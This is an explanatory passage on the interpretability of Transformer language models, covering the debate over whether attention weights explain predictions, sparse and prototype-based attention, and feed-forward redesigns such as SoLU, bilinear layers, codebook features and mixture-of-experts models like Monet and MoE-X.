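They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how steeply the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. The other was how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On film reviews from IMDb, τ between attention and the gradient was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately.

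They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word originally had a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found some that were almost completely different. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few words in them had a large effect, probably because those words decided the predictions.

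These results make sense if the recurrent network has already spread the relevant information over all the vectors. If three words contribute 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 to a score, any weighted average of them lies between 0.98 and 1.02, so the weights hardly matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other importance measures convincing but objected to their experiments with altered weights. The components that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so weights that no trained model would produce are poor evidence about how such models work. Jain and Wallace had also searched for altered weights separately for each text. For a film review with 179 words, the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an alternative explanation doesn't make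 the original one false.

To find out whether a trained model could produce such weights, they trained an adversary, a second model that imitates the first model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its loss was

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second measures the difference between their attention weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

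They also ran simpler tests. One fixed all attention weights at the same value to see whether the task needed attention. Another used weights from the recurrent models to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Task | Recurrent model, own weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Trained adversary | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
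|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these tasks as unsuitable tests. On the remaining four, the adversaries had substantially different weights from the original models but performed about as well. The average difference in weights was between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. This partly confirms Jain and Wallace's claim, because it shows that trained models can reach such weights. With a larger $\lambda$, the IMDb adversary came very close to the maximum difference, and its F1 score fell only to 0.888. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that predictions changed more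 for a given change in the weights than they had in the earlier search.

Their main evidence in favour of attention is in the last two columns. On three of the four tasks, the original weights guided the simple network much better than the adversary's did. The adversaries in the last column were pushed more strongly towards different weights. This result suggests that attention learns to favour words that are informative on their own. But in a recurrent model, the vector at an uninformative word may carry information from its neighbours, so weights that don't help a network that reads each word alone could still describe the recurrent model's computation correctly. The test is therefore better evidence that the original weights are plausible than that they are faithful.

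Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar distinction in their conclusion. If an explanation only has to be plausible to people, alternative explanations don't invalidate it. If it has to reflect the model's actual computation, they think the adversarial models should make researchers cautious.

### What later work added

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides had mostly wanted to know which input words were responsible for a prediction. It recommends using saliency methods, such as the gradient measure, instead of attention because they are designed for that purpose. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether explanations based on attention make people trust and rely on a model more. It used only tasks on which attention agreed well with other importance measures, and still concluded that attention doesn't work as an explanation.

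*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports how much attention a model paid to parts of an instruction not to use a certain word. In the cases where it most often failed, the average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a single head.

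The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate would not end soon. But the split into two circuits explains why attention weights alone can't show how important a word was. The weights come from the query–key circuit, and the effect of reading a position also depends on the output–value circuit. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a position with an output of 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a position with an output of 5 adds 0.5. Attention weights are reliable evidence of where a head reads, but researchers need an intervention such as ablation to find out whether this affected the prediction.

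### Weights that are exactly zero

Jain and Wallace thought that sparse attention might be more transparent, because a head takes nothing from a position with zero weight. Softmax can't produce a weight of zero, because $e^s$ is positive for every finite score $s$. Small weights can also add up. If 1,000 tokens each have a weight of 0.0005, together they make up half of the head's total attention weight.

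Entmax is a family of functions that can give exact zeros:

$$w_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)s_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. Larger values of $\alpha$ make more of the weights zero. The table uses the scores from the earlier worked example of attention.

| Function | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
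|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Entmax, α = 2 (sparsemax) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 1.5$, entmax halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, subtracts $\tau = 0.089$, replaces negative results with zero and squares what remains.

Correia, Niculae and Martins used this function in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) and let each head learn its own $\alpha$. Some heads became sparse while others still spread their weight widely, and translation quality was about the same as with softmax.

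An attention weight of zero rules out only direct influence from a token. In the induction example, the layer-2 head could give the first A a weight of zero and still depend on it through the information about A held at B's position.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from an ordinary trained language model and continue training it until most attention connections are gone. For each pair of positions in each head, they add a gate that is either open or closed:

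$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad y_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the softmax weight, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns the score into the probability that the gate is open. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −5 gives 0.7%. Because the gates reuse the existing queries and keys, the method can start from the trained weights.

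The remaining weights aren't rescaled to sum to 1, so a head can give every token zero weight, which entmax doesn't allow. In later layers, ordinary GPT-2 puts much of its attention on the first token, probably because softmax forces each head to put its weight somewhere. In the sparse version, this attention is nearly absent from the sixth layer onwards.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the prediction loss stays at or below a target $\tau$:

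$$\min_\theta \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{loss} \le \tau$$

The sum also runs over all heads and layers, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The method automatically increases the pressure towards sparsity when the loss is below the target, which closes more gates, and reduces it when the loss is above the target.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
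| Weights | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Longest text in this training | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Training time on one processor | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. According to the abstract, the original loss is retained, but the targets allow a small increase. Draye and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison using a Llama model from Meta with about 1 billion weights. They gave a dense and a sparse version the same extra training on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the dense version scored 0.918 and 0.925, and the sparse version scored 0.919 and 0.922.

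To compare circuits, the researchers ranked attention heads by how much each one affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They kept the top-ranked heads and froze the rest, adding heads until they recovered 90% of the preference. On a task of copying a repeated string of letters, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9, most of them with clear induction patterns. Across tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual connections. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler, because the reduction in connections is partly a direct result of removing more than 99% of the connections beforehand.

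Draye and colleagues also traced how features in earlier layers influence features in later ones, using a separately trained network that approximates the feed-forward layers. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the effect of "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

The circuits found in the sparse model don't necessarily explain the original model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 on two tasks, only 40–50% were the same. The overlap among individual connections was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They accept this because they aim to replace a complicated computation with a simpler one. Someone who wants to understand a deployed model would have to deploy the sparse version.

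According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main limitation of this approach is that it requires fine-tuning an already trained language model. Draye and colleagues say it remains an open question whether training with sparsity from the start would produce simpler circuits.

### Replacing attention with prototypes

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, ICML 2026) routes all communication through a fixed set of channels, whereas sparse attention still gives every text its own pattern of connections. Each channel belongs to a prototype, a vector learned in training that stays the same for every text. The model has 32 prototypes per layer and otherwise closely follows Meta's decoder-only Llama 3.

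The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with prototypes in every layer. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) described an earlier design, Proto-Trex, which put prototypes on top of a pretrained Transformer. Those prototypes represented typical training examples for a classification task.

Each token first writes to the channels. Its vector's dot products with the prototypes $P_k$ go through a softmax, which divides its contribution among the 32 channels:

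$$g_{jk} = \mathrm{softmax}_k(x_j \cdot P_k)$$

Each channel keeps a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote, in which older tokens count less:

$$m_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, g_{jk}\, V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, g_{jk}}$$

The current token then reads from the channels, again through a softmax over prototypes:

$$y_i = U\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}_k\big(W(x_i) \cdot P_k\big)\, m_{ik}\Big)$$

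$U$, $V$ and $W$ are weight matrices, and the formulas leave out a learned scaling factor in each softmax. The decay rate $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, determines how long a channel retains information. Suppose $\beta_k$ is 0.5. The token two positions back wrote 4 with a gate of 0.9, and the last token wrote 10 with a gate of 0.1. Their weights are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the channel holds (0.225 × 4 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.275 ≈ 5.1.

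The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the text, because each channel needs only the running totals of the numerator and denominator. For 1,000 tokens, an ordinary attention head compares about 500,000 pairs of positions, while a prototype layer makes 32,000 comparisons for writing and another 32,000 for reading. But each channel blends its contents into one average, so the layer can't pick out a single earlier token as exactly as an induction head can.

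Yordanov and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary Transformer and two models whose computation also grows linearly with text length: Mamba, a modern recurrent design, and DeltaNet, which uses linear attention. The larger models have 12 layers and trained for ten passes over 250 million tokens. GLUE is a set of English comprehension tasks. The Elo ratings come from a language model that compared pairs of generated texts.

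| Measure | Ordinary Transformer | Mamba | DeltaNet | Prototype Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, larger models | 25.8 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| GLUE average | 71.6 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| Elo rating of generated text | 975 | 1,042 | 962 | 1,021 |
| Perplexity, small models, 2,048 tokens | 61.9 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 83.0 |
| Texts processed per second, 2,048 tokens | 100 | 36 | 44 | 39 |
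| Texts processed per second, 131,072 tokens | 0.20 | 0.57 | 9.41 | 0.65 |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity is 14% higher than the ordinary Transformer's, an increase in loss of about 0.13. That is about twice the increase from removing layer normalization from GPT-2 Small, though the models and texts differ. The language-model judge rated the Prototype Transformer's writing 46 Elo points above the ordinary Transformer's, which corresponds to winning only about 57% of comparisons.

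The design falls further behind the ordinary Transformer as texts get longer. In the small models, its perplexity was about 15% higher at 256 tokens and 34% higher at 2,048. Doubling the size of its vectors reduced the perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 83.0 to 70.2, so Yordanov and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited capacity of the channels. The design becomes faster than the ordinary Transformer only at about 32,000 tokens, far beyond the lengths at which they measured prediction quality.

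### Whether the prototypes have nameable meanings

A prototype never changes, so one label for it could apply to every text. To test whether such labels fit, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten texts that activated each prototype most strongly. They had GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, name their main theme and rate how clearly it stood out. They did the same for the ordinary Transformer's attention heads and for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that Transformer.

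| What was rated | Clarity of main theme (1–10) | Coverage of main theme (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best selection | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Control without real features | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

The prototypes score highest but still average nearly four unrelated themes each. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that some prototypes are polysemantic and that the labels are approximations. The prototypes' lead over the sparse autoencoder is also small compared with the variation between features (the standard deviation of clarity scores is about 1.9).

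They also tested whether a prototype's label predicts what happens when they block its channel. One prototype in the tenth layer responded to words such as "women" and "girls". Blocking writes to its channel lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6%, from about 3.2% to 2.7%, in the sentence that had activated the prototype most strongly. But over five sentences, the probability fell by 3.1% on average, and in two of them it rose. Results were more consistent for a prototype associated with New Zealand, where the probability of "Zealand" fell by 10% on average over four sentences.

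Two more models, trained from different random starts, developed a prototype for terms related to COVID. But in one of them, blocking the prototype's channel raised the probability of "COVID" by 27% in one sentence and lowered it by 22% in another. Similar concepts seem to recur between training runs, but a prototype's label doesn't reliably predict the effect of an intervention. Perplexity mostly changed by less than 1% across these experiments. This supports the claim that the edits have few side effects, although an edit with a small effect on its target would also leave perplexity nearly unchanged.

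In another experiment, Yordanov and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed after small edits to a sentence, such as a typo or a synonym. They then forced the model to use the gates from the original sentence. If the effect of an edit passed mainly through the choice of channels, this should have removed most of the difference. It reduced the average difference by about a fifth for punctuation and a tenth for typos, and by very little for most other edits. Much of the effect must therefore pass through the vectors themselves. A prototype's label describes which tokens write to a channel, but the vectors they write are unlabelled, and ordinary feed-forward layers then process the result.

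## Feed-forward layers

Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. In a typical decoder-only block with $d$ numbers per vector and $4d$ feed-forward neurons, attention has about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward layer has $8d^2$. About two thirds of the block's weights are therefore in the part that researchers have found hardest to interpret. Some redesigns change the function between the feed-forward layer's two matrices. Others limit the layer's output to entries from a learned list, or split the layer into many small networks, only a few of which act on each token.

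### Detecting patterns and writing responses

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe the layer as a memory. Without the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, the feed-forward formula is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\ x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$, the neuron's key, is column $i$ of $W_1$, and $v_i$, its value, is row $i$ of $W_2$. The key detects a pattern in the input, and the value is what the neuron adds to the residual stream in response. For example, a key might match texts that describe a period of time and end with "a", and its value might make "while" more likely as the next word. These keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every input, whereas attention computes its keys and values from the text.

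To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 passages, and found at least one for every neuron. In the first nine layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as the passage ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning, such as the passage being about television shows, were more common in the upper layers.

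To study the values, they multiplied each one by the output layer's weights, which ranks all tokens by how much the value favours them. They then compared the top token with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A few neurons matched very well. One in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest passages. But for most neurons, the top token doesn't describe the response well.

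The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and 20–35% of the passages fitted no pattern. This makes the memory reading less useful than it would be if each neuron had one pattern and one response. Superposition would explain these findings, because a key that serves several features responds to all of them, and its value contains parts of several responses. The neurons also act together. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value.

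*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, describes the same problem in terms of features. An interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so a circuit traced through the layer becomes too large to follow. A later comparison makes a more favorable claim about individual neurons in its title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

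### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing only the function between the two matrices. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

With SoLU, neurons with large inputs suppress the others. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature on a single neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

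Using SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a layer normalization after SoLU. They trained models of this version with about 10 million to 50 billion weights, alongside ordinary models that differed only in the activation function. At every size, the SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times as large.

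To compare interpretability, some members of the team looked at 60 neurons from each of ten models without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model | Ordinary | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
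| 64 layers, 50 billion weights | 33% | 42% |

The improvement was consistent across the four smaller sizes. In the largest model, the difference was about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models, so some of the benefit may come from the normalization.

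SoLU was most helpful in the early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. Some early neurons combine the tokens of a word, such as "Trend" and "ing". Others each respond to the word "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans. In the last layers, some neurons instead spell out a word token by token. One responds to "st" and raises the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers".

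The extra normalization has a serious drawback, however. It enlarges vectors that SoLU has shrunk, and even cancels the denominator of the softmax:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

A feature spread over many neurons can therefore pass through as a set of small activations and regain its strength afterwards. To look for this, one member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the normalization than before it. The test was informal and not blinded, but its result fits with performance recovering only once the model could use small activations again. Elhage and colleagues conclude that SoLU makes some features easier to read and may hide others more deeply.

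They later became more pessimistic about their measure too. A neuron's strongest activations may share a single theme while its weaker ones don't, and a design that rewards large activations can make the strongest ones more consistent without improving the rest.

### Gated and bilinear layers

Most current language models use gated feed-forward layers, which have two input matrices, $W$ and $V$. One product passes through a non-linear function $\sigma$ and then multiplies the other, number by number, before the output matrix $P$:

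$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = \big((xW) \odot \sigma(xV)\big)P$$

In SwiGLU, the most common version, $\sigma(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$ and multiplies the two products. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) shows that removing $\sigma$ makes it possible to analyse the layer from its weights alone.

With ReLU, the set of active neurons depends on the input, so no single table of weights describes what the layer does to every input. A bilinear neuron has no such switch. If $w$ and $v$ are its columns in $W$ and $V$, its activation is

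$$(x \cdot w)(x \cdot v) = x\,Q\,x^T, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(wv^T + vw^T\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ gives a fixed weight for every pair of input numbers. To study a particular output, such as the logit of one token in a one-layer model, we add up the matrices of all neurons, each multiplied by the neuron's effect on that output. The sum is again a symmetric matrix, and every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1, with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each. The output is then

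$$x\,Q\,x^T = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x \cdot e_i)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in the input that affects the output independently of the others. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors account for most of the output.

Take an input with two numbers, $n$ for the presence of a negation such as "not" and $s$ for negative sentiment. A neuron with $w = (2, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ has the activation $2n \times s$. Its matrix, eigenvalues and eigenvectors are

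$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\ e_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad \lambda_2 = -1,\ e_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

so the activation is $\tfrac{1}{2}(n+s)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(n-s)^2$.

| Input | $n$, $s$ | First term | Second term | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

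The two terms cancel unless negation and negative sentiment occur together. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. It raises the probability of words such as "good" when negation is combined with negative sentiment. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66), as in the example.

The two eigenvectors only approximate the real circuit. When the output was active, they together predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.76, and Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also measured many other outputs in this model and in two others, with 12 and 16 layers. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most outputs two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation, so much of the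 computation lies in the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues.

The strongest evidence comes from image classifiers. In one public challenge, a network had to classify handwritten digits by their similarity to a hidden target image. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and could then identify the target from its top eigenvector without using the dataset. Other researchers had solved the challenge on the original network, but needed the dataset and a hint. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that regularizing the network, by adding noise during training and keeping weights small, made the features in the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

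Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU, with equal loss for equal training time and marginally higher loss for equal data. Eigenvector analysis of these layers requires choosing an output direction first. In deep language models, these directions come from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depends on data. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, which the model's features may not be. The analysis quickly gets harder across several layers because each bilinear layer multiplies its inputs in pairs, so two in a row multiply them in groups of up to four, even before accounting for attention and normalization.

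In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues suggest that gating itself makes a model more modular, because the gate suppresses some features for some inputs. They cite no experiment for this, and it is open to doubt because sigmoid gates seldom turn a neuron off completely, and current models still have many polysemantic neurons even though gated layers are standard. Bilinear layers are easier to interpret because they remove the gate's non-linear function, so they don't support the suggestion either. A direct test would train gated and ungated models with the same data and loss and compare their neurons.

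### Codebook features

After a feed-forward layer or an attention head, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin et al., 2023) replaces the activation vector with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. The rest of the model receives only this sum.

Suppose a layer outputs (2.9, 1.2) and the codebook contains (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 2). If the model may use two entries, it replaces the output with the sum of the first two, (3, 1), and loses the difference of (−0.1, 0.2). Training minimises both the prediction loss and the size of these errors, so the model and its codebook adapt to each other.

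The codes are part of the model's own computation, unlike the features of a separately trained sparse autoencoder. An analyst can list every passage that used a particular code and switch the code on or off. Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebook before the output is added to the residual stream, which leaves the stream intact. The stream still adds up codes from many layers and heads, so later layers receive a mixture of them.

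The number of possible outputs grows quickly with the number of codes per activation. With a codebook of 1,000 entries and one code at a time, a layer has 1,000 possible outputs, and a person could look at all of them. With eight codes at a time, it has about 2 × 10¹⁹, so people have to interpret individual codes and hope that these explain the combinations. The method doesn't guarantee that a code has only one meaning. Gao and colleagues also point out that the experiments cover relatively small language models and few tasks.

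### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives each expert a score, keeps the highest scores and turns them into weights $g_i$ with a softmax. The output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is zero for the experts that the router didn't choose. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts don't run at all.

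Developers use this design because it lets a model store many more weights without doing much more computation per token. The router learns whatever choices lower the prediction loss, whether or not they group tokens by meaning. An additional loss term usually pushes it to use all experts about equally often, so that none goes unused. This balancing can make it harder for experts to develop roles that people can interpret. If a layer has 64 experts and uses eight per token, equal use means that each expert handles 12.5% of all tokens, far more than an expert for Portuguese or chess would normally receive.

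Still, a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are zero for any given token, as *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows. This should make it easier to interpret, because the extra neurons leave more room for separate features and there is less interference when few neurons are active. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less superposition in small artificial models when the router used a smaller share of the experts.

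### Monet

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) take this idea to an extreme, with 262,144 experts in every layer. They argue that ordinary models have so few experts that each has to cover many unrelated subjects. Storing this many experts separately would take too much memory. PEER, an earlier design with one neuron per expert, would need 4.3 billion weights per layer for a million experts and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

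Monet builds its experts from shared parts instead. In the simpler of its two versions, a layer stores 512 first halves, each with an input matrix $U_i$, and 512 second halves, each with an output matrix $V_j$. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

The router also works in two parts, scoring the 512 first halves with one half of the token's vector and the 512 second halves with the other. An expert's weight is the product of the two resulting weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.3. This method, product-key composition, needs 1,024 scores instead of 262,144. A second version divides each expert into a left and a right part rather than an input and an output part.

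Two additional loss terms push the router to use the experts evenly and to choose among them with high confidence. The second term should make the experts more specialised.

Park and colleagues compared three sizes of Monet with ordinary models based on Meta's LLaMA design. They trained all the models on 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, first without examples in the prompt and then with five.

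| Weights, LLaMA and Monet | LLaMA | Monet, input and output parts | Monet, left and right parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 and 850 million | 46.3%, 49.2% | 44.6%, 46.6% | 45.3%, 48.5% |
| 1.3 and 1.4 billion | 48.4%, 51.8% | 46.3%, 48.7% | 47.8%, 51.0% |
| 3.8 and 4.1 billion | 52.0%, 56.7% | 50.3%, 53.5% | 51.1%, 55.0% |

The better version of Monet scores between 0.6 and 1.7 points lower than LLaMA, although it has about 8–10% more weights. The gap is largest in the largest model. Using only some parts for each token usually reduces computation, but Monet computes all of them and multiplies the unselected ones by zero so that it runs efficiently on existing hardware.

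The evidence that individual experts have single meanings includes lists of the tokens they respond to. Park and colleagues label one expert in the 1.4-billion-weight model "Chemical Compounds". Its strongest examples include the formulas HClO, SO₂ and CCl₄, but also "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which appear to be names of product mixtures. The expert may respond to formula-like notation in general rather than to chemistry.

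Park and colleagues also tested whether they could remove knowledge from a trained model by switching off experts. They report that this let them control subject areas, languages and toxic output without degrading general performance. This test is more demanding than a list of examples because the target ability must fall while the others stay. The result is best understood as blocking access to knowledge rather than erasing it, because each half of a switched-off expert also belongs to 511 other experts, so its weights stay in the model and remain in use. Someone with the weights could restore the blocked combinations.

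The same sharing limits how independent the experts can be. All 512 experts with the same first half detect the same patterns and differ only in their response. It is not yet known whether training can produce units as clean as those researchers extract afterwards. *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a LessWrong post that builds on PEER and Monet, says that failure is a real possibility and would show why such units are harder to build in than to extract.

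### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues first tested whether width and sparsity help. They trained small, eight-layer GPT-2-style models to predict moves in chess games written as text. Researchers can work out the true state of a chess board at every move, which gives them a known standard. For each property of the board, they found the neuron in the sixth layer that best predicted it and recorded that neuron's F1 score. Coverage is the average of these scores.

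With vectors of 512 numbers, a model with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons and a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features reached 0.45 at a similar total size. Sparser activations usually improved coverage too, though the sparsest models weren't always the best. Part of the advantage of width may come from how coverage is measured, because the best of 8,192 neurons tends to score higher than the best of 4,096 even if the neurons are no cleaner on average.

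Their language model, MoE-X, makes two changes to an ordinary mixture of experts. The experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons are exactly zero. The router then favours the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them would require running every expert, so it estimates the number from the expert's weights:

$$\text{active neurons} \approx D\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

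Here $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs for this token. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain value. For two experts with 1,000 neurons each, a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of −1 gives an estimate of 159 active neurons and a ratio of 0 gives 500, so the router ranks the first higher. The estimate assumes that an expert's weights are drawn independently from a bell curve, which becomes less plausible as training gives them structure.

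MoE-X's router selects experts by how sparse their responses are likely to be, and only indirectly by what the token is about. An expert with no active neurons would get the best score, so the prediction loss has to keep experts from becoming inactive. If MoE-X is easy to interpret, this is mainly because of its neurons rather than its choice of experts.

Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X has lower perplexity than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders. The comparison with GPT-2 is a weak test of how much ReLU and the new router worsen prediction, because a mixture of experts stores more weights than a dense model that does the same amount of computation, and so usually predicts better. An ordinary mixture of experts of the same size would be a better baseline.

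### Mixture of decoders

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) decomposes a dense feed-forward layer into a mixture of decoders. Gao and colleagues group this design with Monet because both build a very large number of small sublayers from a compact set of weights. Each sublayer applies a specialised linear transformation, and only a few are active for each token.

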